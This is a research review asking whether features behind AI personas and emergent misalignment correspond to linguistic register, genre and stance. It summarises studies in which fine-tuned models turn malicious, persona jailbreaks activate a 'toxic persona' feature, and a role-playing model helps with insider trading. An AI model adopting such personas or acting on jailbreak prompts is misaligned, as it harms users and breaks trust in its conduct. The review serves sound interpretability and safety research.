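and this is another linear probe. A successful probe for, say, the narrative dimension would therefore be unsurprising. Any model that keeps track of past tenses and third-person pronouns should pass, even if it never combines them into anything like "narrative".

It would be more informative to know whether such a dimension is one of the main ways activations vary. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) tried something similar for style in *Sampling Reveals Style*. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, averaged the activations for each answer, and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the answers differed most. They steered the model both ways along each direction, and another model described the difference in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm". In Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of these labels matched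 a stylistic control that human annotators had independently asked for. When they applied the same analysis to embeddings of the text instead of activations, only 38% of the labels matched, and the analysis mostly picked up length and shared vocabulary.

Because every answer responds to the same prompt, topic varies little and style can dominate, though it might not across a whole corpus. The result also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-7B, the figure was only 35%, and the leading directions mostly concerned formatting.

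In *LITERARYBIGFIVE*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) come nearest to Biber's dimensions. Citing his work, they defined the axes of literary prose as classicism, ornateness, narrativity, emotionality and analyticity. For each axis, they chose books that exemplify it, such as *Robinson Crusoe* for narrativity, and had GPT-4 rewrite passages in neutral language. They computed the axis as the average difference in activations between the originals and the rewrites. All five axes shared a component running from neutral to literary, which the researchers removed. Because GPT-4 wrote all the neutral versions, that component may also have separated human from machine text. Steering Llama 2 along what was left of each axis changed its rewrites in the expected way, for instance from "caused resentment" to "brought an odium". But the researchers picked these axes by hand, whereas Biber derived his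 from which markers occur together.

Models very probably represent register and genre internally, at least in a weak sense. Most of the evidence comes from probes, which can identify web registers from activations with useful accuracy, although topic helps them and has not been controlled for. Good causal evidence covers only formality in one model, a group of hedges and related markers in requests, and a few literary styles. Formality is the only case where anyone has shown that the same features work across languages. Nobody has intervened on the features that distinguish a news report from an advice page or a review.

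The missing experiment would take little compute. *Neurobiber* tags Biber-style markers up to 56 times faster than comparable programs, so researchers could score a large sample of web pages, find the direction for each dimension, and measure how much of the variation in activations it explains with topic held fixed. To test whether the model represents a dimension as a unit, they could derive the direction for involved text from half of its markers, perhaps contractions and hedges, and steer along it. If questions and "you" also became more frequent, the model would have linked the markers much as Biber's factor analysis does. If only contractions and hedges increased, the dimension would be a pattern in the texts without its own representation in the model.

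## Are the features behind misaligned personas features of genre?

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI came close to intervening on genre features while studying why GPT-4o becomes malicious after training on bad advice. Several of the features they found and steered with have labels such as "scathing review".

### How OpenAI found the features

Wang and colleagues used a method they call model diffing, which compares a model's features before and after fine-tuning. They gave the original GPT-4o and a misaligned version the same 44 questions, passed the activations of both through one SAE, and averaged the strength of every feature over all tokens outside the system message (the developer's standing instructions). For feature i, the change is

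Δ_i = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

They computed this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different fields and one on insecure code. They then ranked all 2.1 million features by their average across the models and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases as candidates.

An increase may be only a by-product of fine-tuning, so the researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed strength. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers. The ten features that produced the most misalignment within that limit also reduced misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the fine-tuned models.

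The researchers chose the ten features before interpreting them, so the labels had no influence on the choice. They then interpreted each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most. In the table, each feature's number is its rank in the list of increases. The last column gives some of the words whose probability the feature's direction raises most directly. These words are a clue to the feature's meaning that doesn't depend on anyone reading passages.

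| Feature | Description | Words it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| #10 toxic persona | toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships | killing, attackers, assault |
| #89 sarcastic advice | satire in the form of bad advice, encouraging reckless or unethical schemes | preferably, missions, cycles |
| #31 sarcasm/satire | a sarcastic or satirical tone in reported speech | fake, pretend, Galileo |
| #55 sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer banter | magically, idiot, scheme |
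| #340 "what not to do" | sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense | misuse, dishonest, underestimate |
| #274 conflict in fiction | fan fiction from many pop-culture franchises | punish, creepy, sinister |
| #401 miscellaneous fiction/narration | text of mixed genres | liberated, rehabilitation, otherwise |
| #249 understatement | playing down significance in fictional stories | casually, harmless, accident |
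| #269 scathing review | snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences | miserable, pathetic, lousy |
| #573 first-person narrative | reflective prose and dialogue in the first person | relish, joy, paradox |

Nine of the ten labels mention a way of writing. The four features with the strongest effect are the toxic persona and the first three sarcasm features. The features for plain narration have weaker effects.

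### Kinds of writing or kinds of speaker

Wang and colleagues remark that many of these are "context" features, which reflect properties shared across long stretches of a document. The words on which such a feature activates most strongly often have no obvious connection with its label. This fits both the register reading and the character reading, because the markers of a register occur throughout a text and a character in a novel also stays the same for many pages.

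Three published passages that strongly activate the toxic persona feature are a transcript of wartime airmen who enjoy recalling the houses they shot at, a satirical history that praises Texas for reintroducing slavery with prisoners of war, and a news report about an award for the year's most sexist remarks. The genres differ, but in each passage somebody treats cruelty or contempt as a joke.

In chat transcripts, the same feature responds to jailbreak prompts, especially those that tell the model to become a character without rules. The researchers tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts from the web. The feature is more active on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind about 93% of the time. The other kinds include requests for harmful advice as part of a piece of fiction, so the feature does not simply respond to any request for a story.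 However, persona jailbreaks are also fairly formulaic texts that people copy and adapt, so this test can't fully distinguish a response to a character from a response to a genre.

Sarcastic advice is the best candidate for a genre feature. Its top web examples are a yoga lesson with instructions to crash onto your neck, a guide for executives who want a hostile workplace, and a column on solving global warming by ignoring it. All three imitate how-to articles, and parody instructions are a familiar genre with a recognisable structure.

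On chat transcripts, though, the three strongest sarcasm features are most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, which is why Wang and colleagues call them "sarcastic persona" features. The features may represent sarcasm itself, a stance that the web pages and the instructions share. This explanation is simpler than concluding that a persona in a chat and a genre on the web are the same thing inside the model.

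Characters such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI trained to give bad answers. This slightly supports the view that the features represent characters, although a model's description of itself is weak evidence about its features.

### What different bad data activate

Which of the ten features activate depends on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice mostly activates the features for sarcasm/satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while subtly wrong advice activates the understatement feature. Insecure code produces the most distinctive pattern.

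The patterns make sense given the data. The obviously wrong answers are often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, and a reader who found one on the web would probably take it for a joke. The subtly wrong answers contain more technical detail and no visible joke. They usually make something dangerous sound ordinary, and the understatement feature promotes words such as "harmless", "casually" and "accident". Making light of harm is an unsafe stance, and a model can do it in the register of normal advice.

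Behaviour differs in a roughly matching way. Models trained on obviously wrong advice give more satirical or absurd answers, and steering with the feature for sarcasm in fiction produces such answers most easily. Models trained on subtly wrong advice are less likely to joke or to recommend crimes. Those trained on insecure code more often mention violations of privacy or a desire for control. Steering with the toxic persona feature makes a model recommend illegal acts without increasing its factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm/satire feature can produce such errors.

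The match is only partial. No single feature reproduces the behaviour of any fine-tuned model, and the comparison of satirical answers uses one training run per dataset. The toxic persona feature is also more active in every misaligned model, whatever the training data, even when only 5% of the data are bad. It seems to be what the models have in common, with sarcasm or understatement added depending on how the bad advice is written.

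Wang and colleagues also checked which features increase on the fine-tuning examples rather than on the 44 test questions. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were all among the top 100. The features for conflict in fiction and for first-person narrative were not in the top 1,000. This is evidence against explaining the effect of the training data by genre. The test questions include one about what the model would do as ruler of the world, which invites a story, so the narrative features may have increased because of the questions.

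The features the method finds also depend on which misbehaviour the researchers test for. When they repeated the procedure with a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, and tested it for deception and sabotage, the best features they found were for one character lying to another and for descriptions of crimes, neither of which is a genre.

### The features that fine-tuning weakens

The evidence for register is much better at the other end of the ranking. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the first study, the researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. They strengthened each one in the misaligned models and looked for those that restored good behaviour. The ten best were

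- explanatory content for consumers
- notices of sad news
- answers in question-and-answer pages (two features)
- quotations in official announcements
- directive advice
- planning advice
- lifestyle advice
- supportive advice from peers
- formal legal and financial documentation.

A corpus linguist could use most of this list as a set of register categories. Advice, explanation and official announcements are situations with recognised purposes, and none of the labels describes a character.

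The explanatory feature fell the most and had the strongest effect. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. In web text, it is most active in instructional articles. In chats, it peaks on the token that opens every assistant reply. When the researchers strengthened it, another model described the answers as clear, neutral and practical. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" feature. If that is right, ChatGPT's default character is to a large extent the voice of a helpful how-to page, and persona and register are nearly the same thing in this case.

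However, weakening these features in the original model mostly did little to make it misaligned. Weakening the explanatory feature made its answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI concludes that these features protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic and sarcastic features drive it. This suggests that leaving the register of helpful explanation can make a model odd, but that something else is needed to make it malicious.

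### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*, independently did similar work, which they published after OpenAI's study. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice and measured the change in activations at the last token before the answer. They took the 200 features, out of 131,072 in each SAE, whose directions were most similar to that change. They then chose ten per model by reading labels Claude wrote and steering the models on 32 two-option questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet.

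Removing these ten features at a single layer significantly reduced misalignment, though not to zero. The lists were also fairly stable across training runs. With three runs per model, 145 of Llama's top 200 features and 158 of Qwen's appeared in all three.

But the labels look different from OpenAI's, and only a few resemble a genre. Llama's ten include jailbreaks, manipulation, abusive relationships, scams and supremacist propaganda. Qwen's include two kinds of sarcasm, fictional villains, cruelty and climate change denial.

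The difference may come from the SAEs. OpenAI trained its SAE only on pretraining documents, while about 30% of Arditi and Chen's training text was chat. When Arditi and Chen trained more SAEs on different mixtures, the one trained only on pretraining text had far fewer features relevant to misalignment, though they regard this result as preliminary. An SAE trained on web pages may have no separate feature for a chatbot that has abandoned its rules, and its closest features may be for a sarcastic column or a villain's speech. In that case, some of the apparent genres in GPT-4o would come from the text OpenAI used to train the SAE.

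Arditi and Chen also noticed that many of the suspicious features rose after training on good medical advice, though by less. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features so heavily that any further training weakens the suppression a little.

To address this problem, Vetter and colleagues subtracted the activations of a model trained on good advice from those of a model trained on bad advice in the same field, to cancel out the effects shared by both kinds of training. They did this for medical, legal and security advice in four open models, and selected about 30 features per model for steering. The table gives the results, but the limit of 10% incoherent answers applies only to the steering rates. The fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with the highest misalignment rates gave incoherent answers about 18% of the time.

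| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest rate from steering (%) | Highest rate from fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | about 35 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16 | 27 |

The 62% for Gemma 3 comes from the jailbreak persona described earlier, and no other feature in that model exceeded 13%. Gemma 2 had three strong features, which produced quite different answers to the same question. One produced a demand for worship from the whole world, another a set of rules for men and women, and the third a call for collective action.

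As a control, the researchers steered three of the models, each with 50 features chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most during fine-tuning. The highest misalignment rate each feature could produce averaged between 0.06 and 0.20%, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected features. So a rise during fine-tuning does not by itself make a feature harmful, and the labels help to find the harmful ones. Among the selected features, those that had risen more did not have stronger effects.

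Vetter and colleagues could also repair misaligned models by strengthening features that bad data had weakened. In Llama, strengthening a feature for statements about being an assistant reduced the misalignment rate after medical training from 23% to 2%. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite markers of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5% to 1.25%. Linguists would call these stance markers, and they are close to the hedges and possibility modals that Biber and Finegan counted. This is the most direct evidence so far that stance has a causal role in misalignment. However, the judge might give a cruel suggestion a better score if it comes with "perhaps" and "I'm not sure". Someone would have to read the repaired models' answers to check whether the advice itself became safe.

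Two further studies tested how much such features contribute to misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved a misalignment direction into a Qwen model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. The model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, against about 1.1% with random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that the direction forms at least partly during pretraining, as we would expect if personas come from the training text.

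Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept the features from rising during fine-tuning in the first place. They found a set of causal features in Llama by a method close to OpenAI's and added a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = usual loss + λ · Σ_k max(0, z_k − z_k,original)²

Here z_k is the current strength of feature k, z_k,original is its strength in the model before fine-tuning, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The difference has the opposite sign for features that bad data weakens. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction. When the features were found using bad financial advice, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad data, and the models still learned to give the bad advice itself.

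Under prolonged training, however, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers. The selected features are therefore a usual route to misalignment, but not the only one. Any list of ten is a sample of the features that could produce misalignment, so the share of them with a genre in the label is limited evidence about the whole set.

### One million web pages

If persona features come from kinds of text, it should be possible to find those texts. Vetter and colleagues took a million pages from an open pretraining corpus, divided equally among 24 topics. The four models' own training data are not public but probably contain similar pages. For each of 23 harmful features, the researchers computed the average activation on every page and examined the 1,000 pages with the highest averages.

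The top pages for the villain and domination features clustered by topic. They described dark fictional characters, coercive control, or violence presented as self-defence, and many of the character descriptions came from fan sites. The top pages for the sarcasm features varied widely in topic and genre, and shared only irony, mockery and cynical criticism. For some features, no topic made up more than 10% of the top pages, compared with about 4% per topic in a random selection. Blogs and opinion posts on political or moral questions were common throughout.

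These results fit poorly with a simple genre account. A feature for scathing reviews should respond mostly to reviews, but on many topics, since people review films, hotels and vacuum cleaners. The sarcasm features are spread across both topics and genres, as one would expect of a stance. The villain features look more like genre features, because fan sites describe characters in a conventional form. But those pages also share a subject, and we can't tell from the search whether the features respond to the form or the subject.

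The comparison is also uneven because the researchers used the corpus's topic labels to measure the spread across topics, but only formed an impression of the spread across genres from reading. A register classifier like the one behind the HPLT collection could quickly label the same pages. If reviews were 2% of all the pages and 40% of a feature's top 1,000, the feature would favour reviews by a factor of 20. That factor could be compared with the one for the feature's most common topic, and the category with the larger factor would describe the feature better. Even a strong association would not show that those pages make a model harmful, and fine-tuning on the retrieved pages did not reliably have that effect.

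### Sorting the features

None of these studies sorts its features into the categories that linguists use. The table below is an interpretation based on the published descriptions. It places each feature under the one heading that fits best, and a different reader would place some of them differently.

| | Cause misalignment in GPT-4o (10) | Cause misalignment in the four open models (25) | Restore good behaviour in GPT-4o (10) |
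|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 2: first-person narrative, miscellaneous narration | 2: informal expressive style, calls to collective action | 7: explanation, four kinds of advice, official announcements, formal documentation |
| Genre | 3: sarcastic advice, conflict in fiction, scathing review | 1: parody | 2: answers in question-and-answer pages |
| Stance | 4: sarcasm/satire, sarcasm in fiction, "what not to do", understatement | 7: three kinds of sarcasm, extravagant praise, emphatic framing, rejection of conventional wisdom, "the end justifies the means" | 1: sad news |
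| Character | 1: toxic persona | 7: five kinds of jailbreak, villainous declarations, role-play | 0 |
| Topic | 0 | 8: killing, taboo subjects, infidelity, AI and space colonies, gender roles, secret operations, traps, abusive relationships | 0 |

On this reading, only three of GPT-4o's ten harmful features are mainly about a genre. Two of those three, sarcastic advice and scathing review, belong to genres with a typical stance, so six of the ten involve stance. "Genre features" is therefore a misleading name for the set, which looks more like features of mockery and flippancy. Web authors express these attitudes most freely in satire, fan fiction and harsh reviews.

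The features that restore good behaviour are mostly registers. The middle form of the claim, that persona features are largely made of register and genre features, may well be true of the Assistant but false of the characters that replace it.

Vetter and colleagues used the labels to decide which features to test, giving priority to those that mention jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm. A feature labelled "hotel reviews" or "fan fiction" had little chance of being among the 126 they selected, however strong its effect. The low numbers for register and genre in the open models' column therefore mean little. OpenAI's study doesn't have this weakness, because OpenAI steered all 1,000 candidates before anyone interpreted them.

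### How far to trust the labels

This sorting relies on the features' labels, and the label "sarcasm in fiction" may be inaccurate. Three of the web passages that Wang and colleagues print for it are an imagined conversation about the writer's disability, an anecdote about a drink with a Crimean acquaintance who distrusts the European Union, and a comic exchange of emails about unpaid design work. All three are sarcastic dialogue, but none is obviously fan fiction, and two seem to be presented as true. The label "sarcastic dialogue" would describe them at least as well, and it would tie the feature less closely to genre.

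Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DECODE* that there is no correct answer to check such a label against. Different models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and the scores meant to measure a description's quality can also disagree. Their software helps people find failures such as "Missed Context", where the descriptions omit a topic, domain or tone that the examples share. This is a particular problem for register, because a label that names the subject of some passages but ignores their tone would leave out what a linguist wants to know.

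The open models allow a small check of the feature labels. Three of the Llama features and one of the Qwen features that Vetter and colleagues found also appear on Arditi and Chen's lists. The two teams used the same SAEs but had different models write the labels. Both labels for one Llama feature mention psychological abuse, both for another mention jailbreaks, and both for the Qwen feature mention exaggerated, sarcastic praise. The remaining Llama feature is labeled as supremacist rhetoric on one list and over-the-top propagandistic praise on the other. The labels seem reliable enough to show roughly what a feature represents, but not whether it is a stance or a register.

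Top examples also don't show what a feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to a feature's top examples and counted how many of them activated it. Of 1,347 features with good labels, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer. The share may be higher in OpenAI's dictionary, because average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries and OpenAI's has about twice as many features as the largest one they tested. They also left out features that stopped responding when the example was cut to about 20 tokens. A feature that depends on long stretches of text would often fail that condition, so the study has the least data on the features most likely to represent register.

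Researchers could test for overlap between register and persona without relying on feature labels. The slang features that Kialy and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B come from the same public collection of SAEs, and the same layers, as the Gemma 2 features of Vetter and colleagues, so the directions of the two sets can be compared directly. If the features for informal language and those for misalignment pointed in similar directions, that would show overlap, at least for one aspect of register.

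In three examples of steering, the content and stance of the model's answer changed completely, but the text was still recognisably a chatbot's answer to a question. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature and asked GPT-4o to design a religion, it recommended control, fear and ritual sacrifice in an outline with headings and numbered points. Llama, steered towards evil, presented a dinner party of dictators and murderers as a numbered guest list with a short description of each. When Arditi and Chen strengthened a feature for nonsense and asked how to make a quick buck, Llama gave step-by-step instructions that began with folding a paper clip 17 times.

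## Do the main axes of persona space match the register dimensions?

Corpus linguists summarise the variation between texts in a few register dimensions, and AI researchers have begun to summarise the variation between personas in a few axes of activation space. Researchers can compare the full set of dimensions with the full set of axes instead of relying on labels for single features, which leave too much to the reader's judgement.

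### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, produced the most complete map of personas so far. They listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Each role had five instructions, such as one to be a programmer who loves debugging. Under each instruction, three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answered the same 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. A judge model then classified each answer as playing the role fully, playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all.

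The researchers discarded the answers without role-play and averaged the activations at the middle layer over all the tokens of the rest. Full and partial role-play counted separately, so a role could have two vectors, and each model ended up with between 377 and 463. They then applied principal component analysis. If v_r is one of these vectors and v̄ is their average, the first axis is the direction u of length 1 that maximises

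Σ_r (u · (v_r − v̄))²

so it is the direction along which the roles differ most. Each later axis does the same among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Four axes covered 70% of the variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

In all three models, the first axis runs from characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts to roles such as analyst, evaluator and reviewer. Lu and colleagues measured how similar each role's vector was to this axis, and these values correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. They also recorded each model's answers without any role. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, this default Assistant was only 0.03 from the end of the first axis, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine axes. The personas on this list therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

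Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. Its cosine similarity with the first principal component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend this definition because the first component in another model might not capture resemblance to the Assistant.

The later axes are less similar across models. On the second axis, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but both correlate with Gemma at below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and both are almost uncorrelated with Gemma. The researchers named the axes by looking at the roles at each end, much as Biber named his factors, and put question marks after all their names for the third axis.

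Lu and colleagues passed the answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through its base model and repeated the analysis. The first three axes had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, which suggests that the axes come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also supports this, since the directions for character traits changed most early in pretraining and then settled. However, in the Gemma test the base model only processed text in which the chat model had played roles, and a model that distinguished only between kinds of writing could have produced the same axes.

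A second test gives better evidence that the axis tracks characters rather than registers. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B, steered the base models along it, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious mission. The steered models also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. These are changes in the kind of person described, and they appeared in base models that had no chatbot training. But the openings prompt self-descriptions, which are bound to reveal a change of character more readily than a change of register.

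### What moves a model along the axis

In the chat models, steering changes both who is speaking and how. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it named the model and the company that made it. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical voice. Gemma, in the role of a judge, said, "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft." This change in style suggests that the axis carries more than identity.

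Ordinary conversation also moves a model along the axis. Lu and colleagues had other models act as users for up to 15 turns. Conversations about coding and writing kept the target models near the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI made them drift away. A vector representing the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from its previous position (R² of 0.10). Models stayed near the Assistant after requests for checklists, technical explanations and how-to advice, but drifted after emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests for a particular author's voice.

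Register behaves this way too, as it depends on what the situation currently requires. One conversation suggests that values can shift with register. In it, Qwen played an information broker who helps with insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it further from the Assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it was in the Assistant's normal range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. This is a single case, and the passport request may have been easier to refuse. But the result fits OpenAI's finding that a feature for explanatory writing restores good behaviour in misaligned models.

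The axis can also limit harmful behaviour directly. If v is the axis and τ a chosen minimum, Lu and colleagues replace the activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

"Activation capping" raises the activation to a minimum level when it isn't far enough towards the Assistant, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Applying it at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

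Even if the axis turns out to be a register dimension, distance from the Assistant does not reliably distinguish dangerous characters from merely colourful ones. In a further experiment, a model's position on the axis after a role-play turn correlated with how often it then answered harmful questions, but only at 0.39 to 0.52, which leaves at least 73% of the variance unexplained. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

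### Narrative, tone and concept features

An axis averages over many features, so it can't show which ones make up a persona. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at individual features in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model with 34 layers. The model replied to emotional messages either as the Assistant or as one of four personas: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and a dog called Poppy. In a third setting, it wrote short stories. The researchers collected 42,500 samples, each with 50 tokens of output.

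The researchers examined features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". They dropped features that were rarely active, equally active in every setting, or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt. They then steered the model with the remaining features on 12 prompts, had another model describe the effects, and used these descriptions to sort the features by hand.

| Kind of feature | Effect when strengthened | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
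|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | more vivid text with more literary devices | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | a manner of speaking, such as formal, childlike or gritty | 5 | 48 | 36 |
| Concept | a subject, such as dogs, teaching or machinery | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | offers of help, comments on the task, statements about being an AI | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| All selected features | | 108 | 225 | 196 |

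Most of the remaining features affected punctuation and grammar or had no consistent effect.

Danilov and colleagues say the tone features shape the "register" of the voice, although a linguist would probably call some of them, such as "self-deprecating", stance. At every layer, at least 94% of these features also changed how the Assistant spoke, so they are not tied to one persona. The Jamy persona combines the concept "hard work" with gritty and relaxed tones, and Poppy combines "dog" and "young child" with childlike ones. On this evidence, a persona is partly a selection of registers and partly a selection of subjects.

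Random directions served as a control. Among those with a consistent effect, 8%, 10% and 5% changed the tone at the three layers, compared with 5%, 21% and 18% of the real features. Tone features are therefore no more common than chance at layer 9, but two to four times as common at the deeper layers. Almost no random directions had narrative effects, and none induced the Assistant.

The narrative features are also the most closely related to the Assistant Axis. Weakening 11 of them made the Assistant reappear, either as a commentator on the task or in the way the characters spoke. One feature at layer 9 was active in 4% of the Assistant's replies, 45% of Jane's, and nearly all of the other personas' replies and the stories. When the researchers weakened it, a story about a robot began with the chatbot preamble "Okay, here's a short story". They call the state behind this feature Immersive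 Simulation Mode, in which the model writes as the character instead of describing one. It sometimes appeared without any role, most often when users expressed stress (23% of such messages) or anger (16%). In Llama-3.1-8B, a similar feature was inactive at the start of an emotional conversation but reached the level of the role-played personas by the fourth turn.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played personas keep a core of Assistant features that characters in stories lack. Their most striking example is a feature for comforting and validating the user, which was active in at least 99.5% of the replies by the Assistant and by each persona, and in none of the stories. But all of those replies answered either a user with strong feelings or a story about someone who had them, while the stories weren't addressed to anyone. This part of the shared core may therefore come from the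 situation of replying to an upset person, which would make it a matter of register.

### How models write

If the Assistant's end of the axis is a register, the Assistant's prose should have a recognisable place on Biber's dimensions. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured where model-written text lies. They took a broad collection of recent British texts, gave 16 models the first 500 words of each, and compared the models' continuations with the human ones. A person's text also changes as it goes on. On dimension 1, the human texts became less involved by 1.5 points on average in their second part. The researchers therefore divided the average difference between human and model on each dimension d by a standard error:

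b_d = (average difference on d) / (standard error of the change between the two human parts)

This makes models comparable, but standard errors shrink as a sample grows, so b_d can be large even when a reader would not notice the shift.

Most models moved the text towards the informational end of dimension 1 and the explicit end of dimension 3, where the shifts were strongest and most consistent. They also moved it towards the non-abstract end of dimension 5. Academic prose is at the abstract end, so the models' prose is not simply academic. The models imitated dimension 2 (narration) and dimension 6 fairly well.

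The shifts were much larger in Czech, which the researchers measured on eight dimensions specific to that language. The Czech texts became more general, more factual and less directed at an addressee. This resembles the shift towards informational prose in English, although the two sets of dimensions don't correspond exactly.

A model that continues a text already has 500 words of the right register to copy. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* set seven chat models a harder task by giving them only a description of the situation. All seven wrote conversation that was less involved than real speech, and six of the seven wrote academic texts that were more narrative than those by human authors. In how-to articles and fiction, the human texts scored higher on overt persuasion than the models' texts. The models also varied less than people in four of the five registers, and the model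 closest to human writing differed by register.

Other comparisons found differences in the same direction. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found model-written reports more informationally dense than both students' and experts' writing, though its expert articles were unusually interactive. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. When asked for minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. People who revised the same kind of essay typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

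Post-training seems to cause much of this. The base version of Llama 3.1 was the best English imitator in the study by Milička and colleagues, and davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, did very well on dimension 3, where most other models failed. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises the same result from earlier work by Reinhart and colleagues, in which chat models used present-participle clauses two to five times as often as people, and Llama's base versions came closer to human writing. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found less variety of grammar and vocabulary in newer chat models than in older base models, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of post-training from the effect of the models' age.

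Milička and colleagues also came close to measuring a persona directly. They had GPT-3.5 continue the English texts once after a short prompt and once after the long system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The long prompt shifted all kinds of text by a similar and quite large amount. With it, GPT-3.5 wrote more like GPT-4 than like itself with the short prompt. So invoking the Assistant changes the register even when the model is continuing someone else's text, although part of the shift may be due to differences in how the two prompts worded and placed the request to continue.

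These studies all measure models that are imitating or revising other people's writing. They imply that the Assistant has a register that carries over into other kinds of text, but they don't show where the Assistant's ordinary answers lie relative to those of a bard or a bartender.

### The axes beside the dimensions

The table compares the three leading axes of each model with Biber's dimensions. The matches in the last column are judgements based on the role names, because nobody has published dimension scores for the models' answers.

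| Axis | Models | Roles at the two ends | Closest register dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing to assistant-like | all three | bard, trickster, ghost; analyst, evaluator, reviewer | partly 1 and 2 |
| Informal to systematic | Gemma | bartender, podcaster, amateur; theorist, summarizer | 1, involved versus informational |
| Collective to individual | Qwen, Llama | hive, swarm; teenager, procrastinator | none |
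| Solitary to relational | Gemma | archaeologist, philosopher; teacher, tutor | partly 1 and 4 |
| Empathetic to blunt | Qwen | caregiver, healer; hacker, spy | none |
| Passionate to robotic | Llama | evangelist, survivor; mathematician, robot | partly 1 |

Gemma's informal-to-systematic axis is the best match to a register dimension. One would expect a bartender or podcaster to use contractions, "you" and hedges, and a theorist to use long nouns and prepositions. But this is Gemma's second axis, not its first, and the match appears in only one model.

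The Assistant Axis matches dimension 1 at only one end. Analysts and reviewers do write informational prose, but the opposite end of dimension 1 is chat between friends, which is not how a ghost or a prophet talks. Gemma's line about the gavel has more nouns than verbs and no contractions. It also isn't narrative in Biber's sense, because it has no past tense and no third-person pronouns. The personas at the role-playing end seem to share literary language, but Biber's list has no marker for metaphor. Zhang and colleagues found a component in Llama 2 that runs from neutral to literary prose. It might be a closer match, although they removed it as a nuisance.

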